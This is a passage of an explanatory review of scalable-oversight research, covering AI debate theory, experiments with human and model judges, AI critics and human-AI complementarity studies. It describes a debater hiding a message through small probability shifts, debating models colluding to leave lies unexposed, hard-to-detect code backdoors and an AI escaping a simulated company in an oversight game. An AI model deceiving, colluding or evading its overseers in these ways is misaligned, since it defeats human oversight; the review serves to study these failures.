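They prove a narrower result about the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states probabilities. Bob can't successfully object to a very small error, so Alice can shift her figures slightly up or down to send a hidden yes-or-no message. Each shift reveals almost nothing, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while Alice keeps a good chance of winning. The calculation measures how much information the transcript contains, whether or not the judge notices it, so it doesn't show how far a debater could change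 a person's mind.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the cross-examiner look for small errors that consistently go in the same direction over many rounds. This gives the judge more work and does not prevent other kinds of messages.

### When people carry out a check wrongly

People also make mistakes, such as misreading a number or losing their place. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out how many checks a fallible person should do. In their model, one AI system defends a claim and a person checks it piece by piece, accepting it once enough checks pass and rejecting it at the first failure. More checks make the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also give them more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

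Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, even allowing for human error, and a true claim passes each check only 98 percent of the time because the person occasionally makes a mistake.

| Number of checks | Most often a false claim gets through | Least often a true claim gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 92% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

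Accepting at most 5 percent of false claims and at least 90 percent of true ones requires exactly five checks. If the person's accuracy on true claims fell to 97 percent, no number of checks would meet both targets.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the limit on false claims holds whatever strategy the AI system uses, even if each check depends on the answers so far. They also showed that several small checks can succeed where one large check fails, if the small ones are sufficiently easier. This supports decomposition, but only for tasks where small checks have a known chance of exposing a false claim.

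One of their examples shows how demanding that is. An organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If only one of its 200 requirements is violated, the organizer must check 190 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding the violation. But an organizer who wrongly sees a conflict in 2 percent of checks has only about a 2 percent chance of making 190 checks of a perfect schedule without a false alarm. In practice the organizer would look again before rejecting the schedule, but the basic protocol doesn't allow a second look.

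Zhang and colleagues take the human error rates as given. Their simulations used a second language model as the checker and involved no people, so the work doesn't measure how reliable people are or how fast they tire.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving, now chief scientist at an organization called Resolution, and Yudkowsky disagreed about aligning superhuman AI in a 90-minute debate at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They discussed scalable oversight in depth. In gustaf's transcript, Yudkowsky's doubts extend beyond methods to "current human institutions or their close neighbors". His doubts about institutions could be right even if a sound method existed.

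In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, including Irving, (2025) describe debate as a promising way to solve part of the alignment problem for superintelligence. They argue that debate can give AI systems the right training objective if training explores enough strategies, someone solves the obfuscated arguments problem, and the human input is good.

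The theorems are the best argument for Irving's side. The work required by Li and colleagues' protocol depends on ρ and *d*, which describe the argument, and doesn't rise with the debaters' intelligence. However clever Alice is, she can't turn 49 supporting papers into a majority of 99 without misdescribing some of them. If the human judges can assess a single paper correctly, they can catch a debater far more capable than themselves.

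Yudkowsky's best argument, from his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is that playing AI systems against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Two copies of one model would be well placed to do that. The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this, but rewarding wins doesn't guarantee that training produces a model whose goal is to win, and two models with a shared goal might both choose not to point out a lie. Rewinding removes the need for an honest opponent, but only if the question is robust and the model can't leave itself notes.

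Many of the most important claims about a superhuman system may not be robust. The claim that a program contains no backdoor is false if one line is malicious, so checking random lines of a million-line program would be almost useless. Bob could read every line, but he might not recognize a backdoor as well hidden as the ones Goldwasser and colleagues described. Developers could ask for systems with several independent safeguards, so that no single flaw would be disastrous. They could then have AI systems debate whether most of the safeguards work, which is a more robust claim. For this to help, the safeguards would have to fail for different reasons, but a superhuman designer trying to defeat them would look for one flaw that disables them all.

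## Experiments in which people or weaker models judge debates

Experiments can show whether real judges are as reliable as the theorems about debate assume. In most of them, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question that the judge couldn't reliably answer alone. The researchers know the correct answer and count how often the judge picks it.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer scores 50 percent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because raters who can't tell true answers from false ones will reward a model for sounding truthful. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person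 deciding whether to accept one AI system's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. An ordinary chatbot, though, isn't assigned a wrong answer to defend half the time.

Debate has helped judges much more reliably when they lacked information that the debaters had than when they saw everything but lacked the skill to use it. A tenant who hasn't read the lease can settle a dispute once someone points out the right clause, but a patient can look at the whole X-ray and still not know whether the bone is broken.

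### Judges who haven't read the story

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts that the debaters know but the judge doesn't. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both didn't help people who hadn't read the full text. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team added a round of counterarguments, and people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

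Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates and more skilled debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories, and the judge could question both sides and decide when to stop. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges saw only 3.5 percent of the story on average, but they were right in 84 percent of debates, compared with 74 percent of consultancies. The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5 percent, because some questions were ambiguous or were marked with the wrong answer.

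The judges' mistakes suggest why the second expert helped. In 52 percent of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which a debate opponent would have quoted. In 46 percent of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence. Michael and colleagues hoped that more skilled debaters would correct this, but dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

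Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78 percent of its debates and 80 percent of its consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it defended the right one (74 percent). Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. The comparison between debate and consultancy was also imperfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy about four months after it started collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

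Accuracy also leaves out how sure the judges were. Michael and colleagues scored each judge with the formula

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says "50 percent" at the start and stops there scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Confident mistakes account for much of this, because a judge who is 99 percent sure of the wrong answer scores −6.6. By this measure, judges who were right 84 percent of the time did only slightly better than someone who admitted to having no idea.

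In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debate to work with AI debaters on the same kind of question. For the main test, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive one.

| Experts and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | not tested | 74% | 84% |
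| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4, human judges | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo, model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. If the debate result holds in general, training AI systems to win debates will make the outcomes more truthful, as the inventors of debate hoped. But the consultancy result is partly due to the judge's gullibility. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the 2023 team said the model judge sided with the consultant about 90 percent of the time. Such a judge can't score much above 50 percent, however skilled the consultant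 is.

Human judges in these debates could tell fairly well when they were right. When Khan and colleagues excluded verdicts given with less than 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94 percent of those. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

Both teams let the judge see which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues wrote that without this, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not find out. Their result therefore applies to questions where some evidence is beyond dispute and short enough to show the judge.

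### Judges who see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of disadvantage in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine sets, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

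Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the article was hidden, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did best when simply given the article. When nothing was hidden, the results on text questions depended on the judge:

- GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than alone.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate.
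- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did worse.

In the hidden-story experiments, debaters probably helped mostly by finding the right passage. A judge who already has all the evidence needs help with reasoning, and these debates gave little of it. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference.

Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to normal use. It chose the correct answer on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of question. With no opponent, it convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second copy of the AI argued against it, judges caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. This is often worthwhile in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only wastes an example.

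### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps some judges who have all the information and not others. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the solution and could either agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic, but the proposer still defended its own answer, so no model had to argue for something it judged to be false.

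The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with colored grids. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well the judge identifies wrong ones. For each group,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correctly identified}}{2 \times \text{correctly identified} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

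A judge who approves every solution gets zero for the wrong ones, and so can't score above 50 out of 100. For correct verdicts, the last column of the table shows how often the judge had worked through the problem instead of just summarizing what the models said.

| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking, without critic → with critic |
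|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 63% and 13% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 61% and 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 68% and 59% | 1.4, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65% and 52% | −0.2, not significant | 67% → 53% |

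Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps under two conditions. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings that didn't benefit from debate, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Every debater, including those in these two pairings, was better at recognizing right solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

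Second, the judge must check what the critic says. If a critic objects that a program crashes when its input is an empty list, the judge can trace the program with that input to see whether it does. A judge who only notes the objection still doesn't know whether it is true. In the pairings that failed, the judges did less checking of their own once they had a critic.

Where debate worked, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Wrongful approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. This is only weak evidence against the long debates proposed in theory, because those are meant for work that the judge has no time to read, and here the judge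 could read the whole solution.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The three pairings that benefited were also the most capable. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether meeting only one would have been enough. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions, and a simpler prompt cut the first gain in the table from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

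A superhuman critic would easily meet the first condition with a human judge. The second is much harder to meet. People can check an objection about an empty list by running the program, but they may have no way to check an objection to a research strategy, and would then have to trust the critic.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people have stronger feelings about than the plot of an obscure science fiction story. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. They judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical masks, which someone who believes in masks might wrongly reject. GPT-4o argued both sides in debate or one side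 in consultancy, and could cite sources.

| Judges | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Skeptics | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

Debate beat consultancy by 10 points overall. Among people with mainstream views the difference was 15 points, but among skeptics it was less than 5 and not statistically significant. Much of the benefit came from fewer people abandoning right answers. In the mainstream group, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of consultancies and 9 percent of debates.

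Judges were overconfident under both methods. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50 percent" would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that baseline after consultancies and only slightly better after debates.

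The largest experiment with human judges appeared in October 2026 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Carro, Mester and colleagues divided 507 people among five conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, with ten pairs of true and false statements for each. About half of the participants held a false general belief about their topic. For example, a person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably guess wrong about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. Each person chose a statement, read only one debate and chose again, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

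Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but it made people more confident.

These results support debate, but less strongly than they first appear to. The percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debates and 53 afterward. The debate group happened to start about ten percentage points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. It finished only nine points above, and chance could easily produce a difference that large in groups of this size. Its final accuracy of 57.6 percent is also not far above the 50 percent expected from a coin toss, and well below the 88 percent that people reached with verified quotations from a story.

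Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes what people think about related questions. Some participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after, and the second figure was not significantly different from chance. The researchers wrote that the benefit "appeared to transfer" because this group finished with almost the same accuracy as people who answered the question they had read about. But the margin of error on the difference between the groups ran from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the benefit transfers.

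### Pooling several judges

Combining judges' answers gave the best human results in the October experiment. A majority vote among people who had read debates was right 62.5 percent of the time, up from 43.1 percent before the debates. With more confident people's votes given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debates to 65.3 percent after. Carro and colleagues calculated these figures by regrouping answers they had already collected. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, in which case weighting the votes got only two more groups right than a plain majority did. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 63 percent.

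Pooling worked less well for model judges, and discussion sometimes lowered their accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges abandoned a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, this pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1 and 27.8 percent. The judges in those panels also had different invented backgrounds, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped. The finding fits the theoretical work on juries, according to which judges with the same blind spots can't correct each other.

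Results were mixed when a single model judged the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading them. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop might be due to chance. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from training, so debate could add little. Telling models to start from a false belief left more room for improvement, but the experiment then partly measured how persistently a model follows instructions.

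### What happens as the gap grows

Most of these experiments test only one or two sizes of ability gap between debater and judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how oversight changes with the size of the gap. It uses four games in which an opponent tries to get past a guard. One is debate, where the guard is the judge. In the other three, the guard tries to find a backdoor in a program, identify the killer in the party game Mafia, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company.

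Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a guard and another as an opponent. As with the reward model's scores in RLHF, the difference between two ratings determines the chance of winning. On the chess scale they used, a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once the model plays as well as anyone can.

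Debate results were encouraging on most of the question sets. More capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters, presumably because stronger debaters also faced stronger opponents. In the backdoor game, by contrast, general ability helped the attacker more than the guard. Stronger attackers produced more backdoors that worked but did not hide them better.

Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the chance of successfully supervising a system rated 400 points above the guard in general ability. They allowed for several steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps for each game, they estimated the chance of success at 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for backdoors and 9.4 percent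 for the simulated escape.

A debate judge who flips a coin is right half the time, as Engels and colleagues point out, while a guard who plays at random almost never wins the other games. The debate estimate is less than two percentage points better than guessing, so it doesn't show that debate is four or five times as safe as the other methods. It is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. Each debate set had just 20 questions. The estimates for all four games generally got worse as the gap widened, and the data don't show what happens with a gap as large as the one between people and a superhuman system.

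### What carries over to superhuman AI

Assigning sides makes these experiments easy to score, but it also means that consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time. This matters because, in Rahman and colleagues' data, judges were right 84 percent of the time when the consultant was right, but only 37 percent of the time when the consultant was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, consultancy with more reliable AI systems would give the following results.

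| How often the AI is right | How often the judge is right | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 43% |
| 70% | 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 79% | 8% |

If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, consultancy matches the accuracy that debate achieved in that study. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the judge would be more accurate accepting every answer. So for an AI that is usually right, what matters most is whether the judge catches the few wrong answers, and judges accepted 63 percent of those in consultancy. The real figure may be higher, because Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them. This is probably because an AI tends to choose wrongly on the hardest questions.

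Assigning sides in a debate guarantees that one debater defends the right answer. Without assigned sides, two copies of a superhuman system might both reach the same wrong answer, leaving nobody to defend the right one. Debaters assigned to lie may also be unusually easy to catch, since developers train most of these models to be honest. GPT-4's failures when assigned to lie in 2023 show how much that can affect a result. A system that had learned to deceive would be a harder test.

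The small range of subjects also limits the results. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on only ten topics, so their experiment shows much more about how people differ than about how subjects differ. They wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them. The other main human experiments used science fiction stories and claims about one disease. All of these questions have short answers that an ordinary person can understand, even without knowing which one is true. There is no comparable experiment on a 300-page plan or an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

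Model judges can produce far more data than human judges, and Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 model verdicts, but those verdicts are a poor guide to how people would do. Humans did better than model judges with every method in the 2024 story experiments. On COVID-19 claims, models told to imitate the participants reached 78.5 percent accuracy, while the participants reached 70.1 percent. In October 2026, people's judgments improved after debates that made several models' judgments worse. A weak model also has different weaknesses from a person. It may have memorized the answer to a factual question but be unable to follow a short chain of reasoning that most people would find easy.

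The results with human judges offer the most hope for disputes that end in something a person can check, such as a quotation or a program that crashes. A superhuman debater could search millions of pages for the one sentence that settles a question, and the judge would only need to read it. If nothing that simple settles the dispute, the judge must weigh one expert's word against another's, and these experiments give little reason to trust the verdict.

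## Experiments in which people check AI work with AI help

In most debate experiments, one of the two AI systems argues for a wrong answer. In a simpler setup, the judge has a single AI system that is meant to help by answering questions, pointing out flaws or gathering evidence. The judge still makes the decision, so this works only if judges accept good advice and reject bad advice.

### Sandwiching

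In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to test such help. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. Cotra's example was GPT-3, which had learned a lot about medicine but tended to answer questions about illness as a random internet user would. The experiment would succeed if people with no medical training got advice from it that doctors approved of.

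Once a model is better than everyone, nobody can serve as the experts in these experiments. Cotra thought tools that worked across many subjects and skill levels would probably keep working when a model became slightly better than the best experts. One reader of Cotra's essay was less hopeful, because businesses have faced a similar problem for centuries and the reader thought nobody had a good solution. For example, an owner who knows no law has to get a good contract from a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants.

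Bowman and colleagues ran the first test in 2022, using answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, or had five minutes to answer a QuALITY question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could chat freely with an Anthropic model.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, using the best method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
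| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, partly because they learned when to trust it. On MMLU, they mostly believed its facts but not its arithmetic. Some asked about each answer choice in a fresh conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, participants asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story.

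These figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person on each task who had beaten the model without help. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for work beyond human ability. Help raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On MMLU, the average rise was 26 points for confidence and 18 for accuracy. Answers to which the weighted vote gave 99 percent confidence, the highest level possible, were wrong 19 percent of the time.

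### Critics for human raters

OpenAI tested AI critics on summaries in 2022 and on computer code in 2024. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. People who also saw up to eight criticisms from a model listed about 50 percent more flaws.

People with AI help might simply have been accepting bad criticisms, so some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice. People found this flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. The writers also judged the other criticisms, and considered about the same share valid with help (71 percent) as without (73 percent).

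Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could detect flawed summaries with how well it could explain the flaws. The gap between the two didn't clearly shrink in larger models. A model may therefore have information about a problem that it doesn't give the person checking the work.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and wrote a description of each bug. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered program. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which criticisms had caught it. The researchers then trained CriticGPT on these rankings through RLHF.

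CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers typically had five years of experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But CriticGPT also reported more trivial problems and more bugs that didn't exist. A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, and also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 criticisms of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

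$$r + \lambda n$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of passages the criticism objects to and λ sets how much a longer list is worth. Suppose one criticism scores 2.0 and objects to two passages, while another scores 1.4 and objects to five. The shorter one wins if λ is 0.1, and the longer one wins if λ is 0.3. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training a model.

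Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The edited reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but were no more thorough. This filtering is useful as long as people can recognize an invented bug, which was easier here than it would be for a large system because the programs were short and the contractors could run them.

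CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, another contractor read the answer along with the criticism, and in 24 percent of these cases said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critic, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT somewhat, because the contractors who worked with it saw only answers it had flagged, and they read its criticism without seeing any defense of the answer.

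### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

If a person with an AI critic finds no more bugs than the critic alone, it isn't clear what the person adds. Human-AI complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone, requires that they make different mistakes and that there is some way to tell whose answer to use.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found both on a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. They had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave users. The AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of judgments that agreed. The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people and 80.6 percent for a majority vote of several people.

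But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people. Using people's verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. The table compares their results on the 280 difficult sentences with those of raters who had no help.

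| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (71.3% → 79.3%) | No significant change (61.5% → 64.0%) |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | Much better (71.3% → 86%) | Worse |
| Search results only | No change | No change |
| Two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate | No change | No significant change |

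Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much, even though the instructions warned several times that the AI could be mistaken. They did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Quotations were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy. A rater shown a quotation still has to decide whether it supports the sentence being checked.

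When raters with quotations judged the difficult sentences by majority vote, the combined accuracy reached 91.3 percent. Practice may explain part of that gain, because the final group could include people from earlier rounds. By a later experiment, the accuracy of individual raters without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. In that experiment, quotations made no significant difference, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. This is evidence against Cotra's hope that the same tools would work at different levels of human skill.

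### Two kinds of help on harder tasks

Outside fact-checking, it has been harder to show that people and AI together do better than either alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people and GPT-5-mini on tasks that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI scored 68.9 percent and a majority vote of people scored 49.9 percent. The best rule for choosing between their answers scored 69.3 percent, but the study was much too small to establish whether the 0.4-point gain was real.

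Xu and colleagues also had the AI split tasks into parts and gave people the parts the AI was least sure about. This didn't help people detect deception, because the AI split up the wrong task. For example, it turned a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of which asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger study to try to fix these problems. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items in eight datasets. The tasks included deciding whether an AI system was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

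People without help scored 62.5 percent, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet scored 65.3 percent. Their mistakes were often on different items.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which answer to pick would be wrong only when both answers were wrong, and would score 78.0 percent. That figure overstates what is achievable, because some of the disagreement is luck. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, at least one is right 75 percent of the time, but nobody can use their answers to score above 50 percent.

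Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, models, types of help and measures of confidence, and tried several rules for choosing between the human answer and the AI answer in each. Even when they picked the best rule after seeing the results, the chosen answers scored on average 0.3 points lower than the people or the AI, whichever did better. The confidence measures weren't informative enough. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right answer had the higher stated confidence only about 73 percent of the time.

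The study also tested two kinds of help:

- **Suggested answers.** Sonnet gave the rater up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. To discourage raters from simply accepting its favorite, the researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence.
- **Shared subtasks.** Gemini split the task into parts and tried each part several times. If enough of its attempts agreed, it filled in the answer, which the rater could change. The rater answered the other parts. Gemini then split any unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final one for the rater to review.

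Raters' overall accuracy barely changed with help. It was 62.5 percent without help, 61.7 percent with suggested answers and 64.5 percent with shared subtasks. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with suggested answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with shared subtasks.

The averages hide this loss because accuracy rose on the items that the AI got right. If *a* is the share of items the AI gets right, and people's accuracy is *q*₁ on those items and *q*₀ on the others, then

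$$\text{people's overall accuracy} = a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0$$

A small rise in *q*₁ can cancel a large fall in *q*₀ when the AI is right most of the time. The table shows this effect for 1,000 items, using the study's percentages.

| | People right where the AI was right | People right where the AI was wrong | Total right | Ceiling if someone always picked the right source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 498 | 127 | 625 | 780 |
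| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 546 | 71 | 617 | 724 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 493 | 132 | 625 | 766 |
| Shared subtasks with Gemini | 565 | 80 | 645 | 714 |

The second column matters most for oversight, because a person adds nothing by agreeing with an AI that is already right. With help, people corrected about 40 percent fewer of the AI's mistakes. The accuracy that a perfect rule for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's could have reached also fell.

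Shi and colleagues describe this comparison as observational and don't claim that the help caused the drop. They counted the AI as wrong based on the answer it gave on its own, which could differ from what it suggested to a rater. On two of the datasets, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped people. Because each kind of help used a different model, the study can't show which kind is better.

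However, the raters' choices suggest that they relied too much on the AI. In some cases the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. On a test of whether an AI was lying, raters who chose one of the suggestions in these cases picked the right one only 11 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so either they made the same mistake as Sonnet or Sonnet had argued more persuasively for the wrong answer. When people and AI shared subtasks, people often had little left to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtask answers in advance.

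The effect also varied a lot by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while suggested answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. More worryingly, people recognized fewer of the detailed unsafe plans when they had help. They caught 89.7 percent without help, 81.2 percent with suggested answers and 84.9 percent with shared subtasks. They got better at recognizing safe plans, but approving an unsafe plan is usually the more serious mistake.

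### When judges share mistakes

A developer might use Gemini to help a person check Sonnet's work. If Gemini tends to miss the same flaws as Sonnet, a person who relies on Gemini will miss them too. The person's approval then adds little to Gemini's, even though it looks like a separate check.

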